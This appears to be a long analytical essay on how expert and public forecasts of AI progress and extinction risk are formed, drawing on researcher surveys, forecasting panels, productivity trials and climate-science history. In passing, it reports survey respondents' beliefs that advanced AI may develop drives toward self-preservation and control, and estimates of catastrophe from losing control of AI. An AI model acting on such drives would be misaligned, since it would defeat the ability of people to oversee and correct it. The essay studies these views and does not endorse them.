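Ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, can show a model's best performance and hide its worst. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always gets 70 of them right but gets each of the other 30 right only 90 percent of the time. It will score about 97 percent if it gets one try at each question, but only about 80 percent if it has to answer a question correctly ten times in a row to get credit. If the 30 unreliable questions are mostly about diagrams, someone who uses the model to read diagrams will see it fail more often than someone who uses it to edit text.

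A job can expose a person almost entirely to a model's failures. Suppose a model handles a million requests and fails on 3 percent of them. An engineer who investigates complaints could choose from 30,000 failures and would see none of the 970,000 successes. If the next model fails half as often, there will still be 15,000 failures, far more than she can investigate, so her working day will look the same even though the model is much better. Customers may also start to make harder requests, which would lead to more failures.

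People who don't work with AI models daily mostly see the models' best results. If a model completes a difficult task one time in five, it has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a company can show that success in a demonstration.

People's impressions of a model also depend on how they use it. According to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, when customers' software sent Claude tasks directly, its success rate fell to 50 percent at tasks of about three and a half hours. Anthropic estimated that in chat, the rate would not fall that far until tasks reached about 19 hours. The researchers attribute the difference to people in a chat being able to correct the model along the way. Two customers could therefore use the same AI and disagree sharply about how long a task it can manage.

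*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Both impressions could be accurate, because a model can be too unreliable for everyday work and still succeed often enough to do serious harm. An AI accountant that ruins one set of books in ten is hard to rely on, but an AI that breaks into one bank in ten attempts is dangerous. People who judge AI by its everyday mistakes may therefore underrate its dangers more than its usefulness.

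### What people who work with AI expect

The clearest evidence against the proximity hypothesis comes from comparing staff at an AI company with the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of responding staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while only 5 percent of US workers expected the same of their own jobs.

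*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports on an August 2026 survey of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. The two groups had similar opinions of what AI could already do. If working closely with the models made people notice mainly failures, staff should have rated current AI lower than the public did.

The adults surveyed came from an online panel that people choose to join. Unlike staff, they could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 percent did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. Counting those respondents as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure to between 31 and 34 percent and widen the gap. In a repeat survey in late September, after the publicity about Coxon's resignation, the public's figure was 44 percent.

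Self-selection could explain much of the difference. If working at Anthropic changed nobody's mind, and the company drew its staff from a population like the general public, people who expected a Nobel-level discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to work there as people who didn't. That ratio is large but not absurd, and it would be smaller if qualified applicants were already more optimistic than the public.

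Staff also experience AI differently from other workers. Of those surveyed, 59 percent said that a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. People who delegate that much work may never see many of the failures, which weakens an assumption behind the proximity hypothesis.

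Anthropic (2026) came closer to testing expectations about the speed of progress in the June report of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. People in occupations where AI already does a lot of the work expected it to take on about as many additional tasks over the next year as people in occupations where it does little. Those with more contact with AI rated its present ability higher but did not expect faster or slower progress. However, using AI differs from debugging it, and the survey may have missed people who tried AI and gave up.

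A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, gives weak evidence for the proximity hypothesis. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 in March 2027. Respondents thus remembered a rise of about 54 percent in one year but forecast only 25 percent for the next. They may have had a good reason to expect a slowdown, such as parts of their jobs that AI can't speed up. The forecast can be checked in March 2027, but only against what people then say about their own work.

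People who used AI more reported larger gains, which again goes against the idea that working with AI makes people doubt it. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. The proximity hypothesis could explain this, since they spend their time studying AI's limits, but they also know that people overestimated AI's help in one of METR's experiments. METR leans toward thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so the comparison between groups is rough.

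### The programmers who thought AI had made them faster

METR's staff had in mind a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether a programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

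These programmers had just spent hours watching AI make mistakes in code they knew well, and they still overrated it. Experts in machine learning, who had not done the tasks, predicted a cut of 38 percent, which was even further off. That fits the certainty trough, since the people closest to the work expected the least from AI. But the trial measured opinions about how useful AI is now, and someone could overrate that and still underestimate how fast AI will improve.

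In August 2025 METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include no change. METR also considers the new data unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore lost many of the programmers and tasks that AI would have helped most, so the true speedup was probably larger than the table shows.

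If so, AI went from slowing these programmers down to speeding them up within about a year. A skeptic who assumed the 2025 result would last would have underestimated progress, even if they had never debugged a model.

### Forecasts old enough to score

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do various things. They reported the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). For some of these things, the predicted date has passed or AI could do them sooner than predicted.

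| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | 2025 |

The researchers' forecasts were about three years too late for essays and about 25 years too late for the Putnam contest, but too early for laundry. They seem to have misjudged both the pace of progress and the order in which abilities would arrive. The large errors on essays and mathematics fit the proximity hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it because people who didn't build AI were surprised too. In one forecasting tournament, AI specialists underestimated progress on several benchmarks by less than generalists with excellent records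 did, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

Well-known insiders have also overestimated AI progress. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Five years later hospitals still depended on radiologists, and he has since said he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing. Hinton was an expert on neural networks but not on the daily work of a radiologist, which involves much more than reading scans. Hassabis's forecast about disease may have a similar weakness if he knows much more about AI than about clinical trials.

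In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's coding tool wrote about 4 percent of code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That figure leaves out other AI tools and any AI-written code that people submitted themselves, but it is far below 90 percent. Amodei may have generalized from his own company, where agents do much of the work. If so, he made the same mistake that engineers make according to the proximity hypothesis, but by generalizing from successes rather than failures.

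### A comparison that would isolate proximity

Anthropic's staff differ from the public in many ways besides their closeness to AI. They chose to join the company, many of them have a financial interest in its success, and their colleagues mostly share their expectations. Comparing its engineers with its accountants would hold the employer constant, but engineers have different training and may see unreleased models sooner.

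Seniority also complicates the question, because senior people usually do less debugging, own more shares and have more of a reputation to protect. In the 2016 survey, seniority did not predict when researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task, but region of origin did. Researchers from Asia expected it in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74, although both groups built similar systems.

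An AI company could separate these influences by assigning work at random. For three months, half of a group of engineers would investigate failed tasks, while the other half would review a random sample of the same model's work, including its successes. Both halves would have the same access to unreleased models. Everyone would forecast a set of results due within a year, once before the three months and once after. Random assignment would tend to balance differences in seniority, shareholdings, enthusiasm and familiarity with safety concepts between the two halves. Field found that this familiarity was related to worry about catastrophe.

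The experiment would need about 140 engineers in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, if individual forecasts typically vary by about 12 months and debugging shifts them four months later. The company could also choose at random who sees new models early, which would test the value of inside information.

If the engineers who investigated failures moved their dates later, that would show that debugging makes people expect slower progress, but their original dates might have been too early. The proximity hypothesis would be right only if their new dates turned out to be too late, and by more than their colleagues' dates.

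## Which biases most plausibly distort expert opinion on AI

Both camps cite large surveys of people who publish research on AI. Believers can point out that the typical researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 5 percent, while skeptics can point out that only about 3 percent name such a catastrophe as their main worry. How much weight these figures deserve depends on who the experts are and on what might have pushed their answers up or down.

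### Who the experts are and what they say

Nobody is an expert on extinction from AI in the way a cardiologist is an expert on heart attacks, because nobody has observed a case. Surveys therefore rely on people with related knowledge. Machine-learning researchers know how the models work, safety researchers have studied how people might lose control of them, and some forecasters have a good record of putting probabilities on other events. Few people have all three kinds of knowledge.

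Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the best-known survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 replied. They asked about catastrophe in four ways. Nearly everyone answered the last question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Event | Answers | Median | Average |
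|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Machines that outdo people at every task turn out extremely bad for humanity in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the headlines of January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines claimed more than the answers support. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in *FAQ*, a defense of her methods, that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is literal extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned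 about other outcomes.

The 2023 survey reflects opinion in the first year of ChatGPT. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 percent or more. More than half did so in the edition Grace ran in 2024, which appears to be the one Alexander cites.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports more recent figures from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments on short-range questions about world events. In April and May 2026, panelists answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation,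 at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it comes by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

People often quote such dates without stating the assumption behind them. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by the even chance of arrival by 2050 gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by that year. Predicting AGI also doesn't mean predicting disaster, since 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

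The panel has underestimated AI's abilities at least once. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33 percent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

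### Whether there is a consensus

Experts have no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. In the 2023 survey, 42 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome below 5 percent, while one in ten put it at 25 percent or higher. They also disagreed about which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 35 percent choosing a slower one, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one.

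*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

AI researchers agree more about milder claims. In 2023, 70 percent said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does, and 86 percent said AI's role in spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Of those researchers, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed.

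Believers and skeptics can therefore both cite the experts, believers against the claim that the risk is negligible and skeptics against the claim that catastrophe is likely. Both would be relying on testimony, so it matters what else might have shaped the experts' opinions.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

The evidence is clearest for question wording, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people different versions of a question. When large groups then give different answers, it is very unlikely to be because one group happened to contain more optimists.

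Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The pooled answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

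The two versions also differed in other ways. The people asked about occupations first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, and only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured robots when they read "occupation" and computers when they read "task". These differences could justify part of the 69-year gap, but are unlikely to justify all of it.

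The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. When respondents named the year by which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50 percent, the pooled answer was 17 years away. When they instead gave the chance for fixed dates, the pooled forecast reached 50 percent in 34 years. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add an estimate based on how far researchers thought their own areas had come toward human-level performance since they began working in them. If progress continued at that rate, the median time to human-level performance would be 19 years.

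Wording also affects estimates of catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than the broader category. Yet the average estimate was 19.4 percent for the narrower event and 16.2 percent for the broader one. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The phrase about losing control may have raised estimates by giving people a story to imagine.

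Other formats push estimates down. In the last question in the table, respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad" an average of only 9 percent, even though that category could include disasters short of extinction and they were told to assume the machines would exist.

The largest reported effect comes from a study of college graduates rather than AI researchers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes the 2023 study, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

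Some critics conclude that researchers who write "5 percent" may mean almost zero. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. Her reply answers the claim about whole numbers well. But the examples may have made the college graduates think harder about what a small probability is, or they may have pulled every answer toward the odds of being struck by lightning. Nobody knows which format came closer to what people believed.

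An open question gives a different impression again. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, meaning extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. Another 4 percent concerned alignment and control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and in policy.

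The result is compatible with the higher figures from Grace and colleagues, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. Asking everyone for the probability of extinction prompts them to think about it, and asking for a single worry leaves out all their other concerns.

On the panel's question about AGI, panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, but expects her colleagues to dispute it until 2040, should therefore answer 2040. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers to a question of this kind.

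### Who enters the field

People choose their work partly because of what they already believe. This selection should raise estimates of AI risk among safety researchers and lower them among developers. It should also mean that both groups expect faster progress than people who think AI is overrated and study something else.

A self-selected group can differ widely from researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average before it began, while AI researchers had given 16.2 percent in answer to a similar question. The audience were not AI researchers as a group, their questionnaire used broad ranges and slightly different wording, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.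 Even so, people who attend such events are plainly a poor guide to what others think.

Safety researchers also differ sharply from other experts. In Field's survey, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. Selection can't explain all of that gap, because people also learn from their work and colleagues. Separating these causes would require recording students' opinions before they choose a specialty and again some years later.

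### Who answers surveys

Experts who care about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it. If 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction, and 20 percent of them answer a survey while only 10 percent of the others do, 60 of the 130 respondents will be worried. That is about 46 percent of respondents, compared with 30 percent of all the researchers.

The response rate in this example is 13 percent, close to the 15 percent that Grace and colleagues got. A low rate doesn't bias a survey by itself, since this one would have shown the correct 30 percent if both groups had answered equally often. But it allows a large bias. In 2023, 41 percent of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10 percent chance on the question that produced the lowest share. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if nobody who ignored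 the survey would have said the same, to about 91 percent, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is believable. The invitation described the survey as being about the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

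Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry responded at 61 percent of the overall rate, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69 percent, and people in Asia at 84 percent. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median extinction probability of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who took it in North America or Europe, so this imbalance made the survey slightly understate researchers' concern. However, public records can't show the opinions of people who didn't respond.

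Better evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of AI, yet their median was also 5 percent, so it is hard to attribute the overall median to worried people being more likely to respond. The estimate that 41 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more is less reliable. The true share would be about 26 percent if those researchers were twice as likely as others to respond, and about 58 percent if they were half as likely.

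The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is larger but more exposed to this problem. They emailed 99,516 people, offered no payment, and analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the number emailed. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. They acknowledge that people interested in answering such questions probably don't represent the whole field.

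### Financial interest

If working for a company that sells AI had a strong effect on people's opinions, researchers in industry should be much calmer than academics.

In the 2023 survey, industry and academic researchers gave the same median estimate for extinction, 5 percent. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving a median of 30 percent to a future that is good on balance, while academics gave it 25 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. But 7 percent of researchers in firms named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of those in universities and research organizations, which doesn't fit the accusation that industry researchers repeat their employers' sales pitch.

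Some people who have worked at AI companies give far higher estimates of extinction risk than the typical academic. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50 percent. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Alarming figures attract reporters, so these two men can't be taken as typical of their colleagues, but their estimates show that working for an AI company doesn't reliably make people less worried about AI.

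The comparison between industry and academia probably understates the influence of money, since many academics take grants from companies or hope to work for one. It is also weak evidence about executives, who have much more at stake than most researchers. Among ordinary researchers, though, the effect on estimates of extinction risk appears to be small.

Funding could also influence the people who run surveys. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on AI safety, funded the 2023 survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying respondents so that more people would reply. She and her colleagues published their questions and anonymized answers, so readers can judge the survey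 for themselves.

### Famous colleagues and fear of ridicule

Few AI researchers have time to study extinction risk, and many may simply adopt the opinion of someone they admire. Deference could push an estimate either way, because Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe while LeCun dismisses it. It also makes a survey less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of 2,778 researchers were independent, they would largely cancel out in the average. Nobody knows how correlated the errors really are, but if each pair had a correlation of only 0.05, the average would be no more reliable than that of about 20 independent researchers.

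The surveys allow a rough test of whether AI researchers defer heavily to famous colleagues. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public about AI, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction. Heavy deference should have raised researchers' estimates of the risk. On the broadest question about extinction, the median stayed at 5 percent and the average went from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. The average probability researchers gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent.

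Respondents did change their minds on other questions over the same period, as their pooled forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier. The test is still weak. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, LeCun's reassurances may have offset the warnings, and researchers may defer to a supervisor more than to a celebrity. The higher estimates from people who studied in Asia suggest that something local matters. Where someone studied does not affect what AI will do, so those researchers must have had different information, habits of thought or people to listen to.

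Fear of ridicule affects what people say more than what they believe. The evidence for it, such as Coxon's remark about executives, is mostly anecdotal.

One result from the 2023 survey suggests that AI researchers could expect some scorn for sounding worried. Of the 671 respondents who answered a question about people's concerns over future AI risks, 55 percent said these concerns come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many were probably thinking of the public rather than their colleagues, but a researcher who often hears that explanation would still have a reason not to sound concerned.

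Anonymous surveys should remove most of this pressure. If fear of ridicule matters much, it should distort interviews and public statements more than survey figures. Grace recalls that people often assumed, or even said, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which the survey answers disproved.

### Unfamiliar arguments

Experts may also be wrong because they have never encountered the other side's arguments. Their estimates of the risk should be too low if they don't know the arguments for danger, and too high if they don't know the objections. The best evidence on this is a survey by Field. He sent it mostly to authors from a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some professional contacts and safety researchers. The 111 respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about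 AI.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

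These tendencies overlapped. Overall, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible.

The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Among those who knew the concept of scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. However, Field's abstract overstates how little respondents knew in general. It says that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

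Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, but people who already fear AI also have more reason to study it. A newcomer could even learn the concepts and the fear from the same friends at the same time.

Field's survey included a small experiment that might have helped to decide between these explanations. Each respondent read one randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about AI or other technologies or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. None of the warnings changed opinions significantly. That counts slightly against the idea that ignorance causes complacency, but only 87 people got past this stage, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes teaches people much less than studying the subject would.

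The link between knowledge and concern is also weaker than the contrast over the off switch suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Grace and colleagues found a modest difference in the same direction. The median estimate for extinction was 9 percent among researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and 5 percent among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues, too, note that worried people may think about the subject more.

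Field's results for safety researchers deserve particular caution because the survey included at most ten of them, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field carried out the study. Field also didn't test whether anyone knew the main arguments against AI risk, so the survey would not have detected uninformed believers in AI risk, such as those who have never heard a good case for gradual progress.

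### Ranking the candidates

The table ranks the seven possible distortions by how strong the evidence for them is and, separately, by how much they probably shift experts' reported estimates. It leaves out daily work with AI models, which affects forecasts of progress more directly than estimates of danger.

| Possible distortion | Effect on estimates of danger | Rank by evidence | Rank by likely size |
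|---|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Up or down | 1 | 1 |
| Who enters the field | Up among safety researchers, down among developers | 2 | 2 |
| Who answers surveys | Up or down | 3 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar arguments | Down without the case for danger, up without the objections | 4 | 6 |
| Financial interest | Down in AI companies, up in safety organizations | 5 | 5 |
| Fear of ridicule | Toward whatever the group respects | 6 | 7 |
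| Deference to famous colleagues | Toward whatever those colleagues think | 7 | 3 |

Wording's first place is the only ranking supported by large randomized comparisons. The other rankings are partly judgment, and the last column is mostly judgment. Deference has the weakest evidence, but it ranks third for size because an error that many experts share doesn't average out. A reader who gives more weight to the unchanged estimates of 2022 and 2023 would rank deference lower.

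The ranking of biases would also depend on the kind of expert. Financial interest might rank near the top for the chief executive of an AI company, and fear of ridicule could matter a good deal for a researcher speaking on television. For a safety researcher, the choice of career probably matters more than the wording of any question.

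## Charges of alarmism and denial over climate, nuclear power and genetically modified crops

People made much the same accusations of alarmism and denial in older disputes over climate change, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Enough time has passed in those disputes to see who was mistaken about what, whereas nobody can yet check experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI against what happens.

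### Industry campaigns over climate change

Critics of climate science have long accused researchers of exaggerating the danger to win funding and media attention. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) traces the charge through two decades of writing. Climate scientists and environmental groups have answered that their critics are in denial or work for oil and coal companies.

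In 2025 the US Energy Department published a report by five researchers who think others overstate the problem of climate change. In its foreword, Energy Secretary Chris Wright warned against policies "based on fear rather than facts". The climate scientist Andrew Dessler thought the report made a mockery of science (Axios, *Mockery of science*, 2025). Dessler and Kopp (2025) edited a rebuttal with contributions from dozens of scientists, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*.

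Some of the accusations about money could be proved once companies' internal documents became public. A witness told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon set out in 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, and that coal and electricity companies planned in 1991 to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The most detailed plan is Walker's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (1998), which an official of the American Petroleum Institute circulated after a workshop with people from Exxon, Chevron and several campaign groups.

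The planners defined "victory" as the point when average citizens and reporters recognized uncertainties in climate science and supporters of the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases seemed out of touch with reality. They budgeted $600,000, not including advertising, for a media campaign, and $5 million over at least two years for a data center that would find scientists "whose research in this field supports our position". They also wanted to train five scientists who did not have a long record in the debate, and to send material to schools.

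The planners had clearly chosen their conclusion before they looked for scientists to support it, but that alone doesn't make them liars. Walker also wrote that the treaty's supporters were misrepresenting the science and that most true climate scientists agreed with the industry, and he may have believed both claims.

Exxon's own research is better evidence of bad faith. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared 16 temperature projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the 16 (63 percent) were accurate, or ten of 12 (83 percent) if high and low versions of the same forecast are grouped. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science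 could not confirm that fossil fuels had led to any significant warming. In 2005 he brought up sunspots and the wobble of the Earth when discussing the climate on television.

If a company's managers tell the public something different from what their scientists told them, they are being dishonest rather than biased. Supran and colleagues are not neutral, since two of them have advised people suing oil companies, but anyone can check their work against the documents. ExxonMobil rejects their conclusion. In 2019 a New York judge also found that the state had failed to prove the narrower charge that the company misled investors about the likely cost of future climate rules.

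### Whether climate scientists exaggerated

Exxon could have deceived the public even if climate scientists were exaggerating, so the charge against the scientists has to be tested by comparing their projections with what happened. Brysse and colleagues reviewed several such comparisons and found that projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had been too low more often than too high. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimeters a year. Its projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. The projections in the IPCC's first report, from 1990, were too high for both temperature and sea level.

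Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They think it comes from scientists' values, because people who prize restraint demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. In 2007, for example, the IPCC had no reliable model of how fast the polar ice sheets might slide into the sea. It projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100, assuming that the flow of ice would hardly change. Some scientists soon produced estimates as high as two meters.

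Scientists can also be criticized for false alarms. In February 1992 researchers at NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. A warm end to the winter prevented it, and newspapers accused them of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases until the agency had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, later told the researchers that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often more pessimistic than the ones the IPCC published.

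The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls these examples "weak tea". He thinks they show a preference for numbers over qualitative judgment, which could lead to low projections even if nobody was afraid of sounding dramatic. He also names colleagues who made dramatic predictions on poor evidence, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. Another scientist, commenting as Stefan, replies that such people are exceptions. He thinks that anyone who has lived in a stable world finds it hard to imagine a very different one, and that scientists who take bold positions risk ridicule.

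Later research gives only partial support to the idea of least drama. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 temperature projections, the earliest from 1970, with observed warming. Ten matched, four were too warm and three were too cool, so the misses were split almost evenly. A projection can miss because the model is wrong or because the modeler guessed wrongly how much greenhouse gas people would emit. When the researchers allowed for wrong guesses about emissions and other outside influences, 14 of the 17 matched. Schmidt was one of the researchers, so he was partly evaluating his own field's work, but the method and the temperature data are public.

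The evidence of understatement is better for melting ice. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC projected in 1996 that the sea would rise by almost 8 centimeters over 30 years, and it rose by about 9. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters, so its figures for other causes must have been slightly too high.

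Recent errors have been in both directions. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) explains that about a fifth of the newest climate models respond more strongly to carbon dioxide than other evidence allows. A simple average of all the models therefore gives 0.2 to 0.7°C more warming by 2100 than the IPCC's assessment. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* finds that older generations of models match the warming since 1970 better than the latest generation does. Critics can also fairly object to research that relies on RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions that Axios describes as increasingly implausible.

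However, the Earth is now gaining heat faster than the models projected. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* reports that the rate has more than doubled in two decades. *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth* (Douville, 2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why.

If scientists exaggerated to win funding, their errors should mostly be overestimates, and they aren't. Climate modelers also published the warning that some models project too much warming, although hotter projections would have made their subject seem more urgent.

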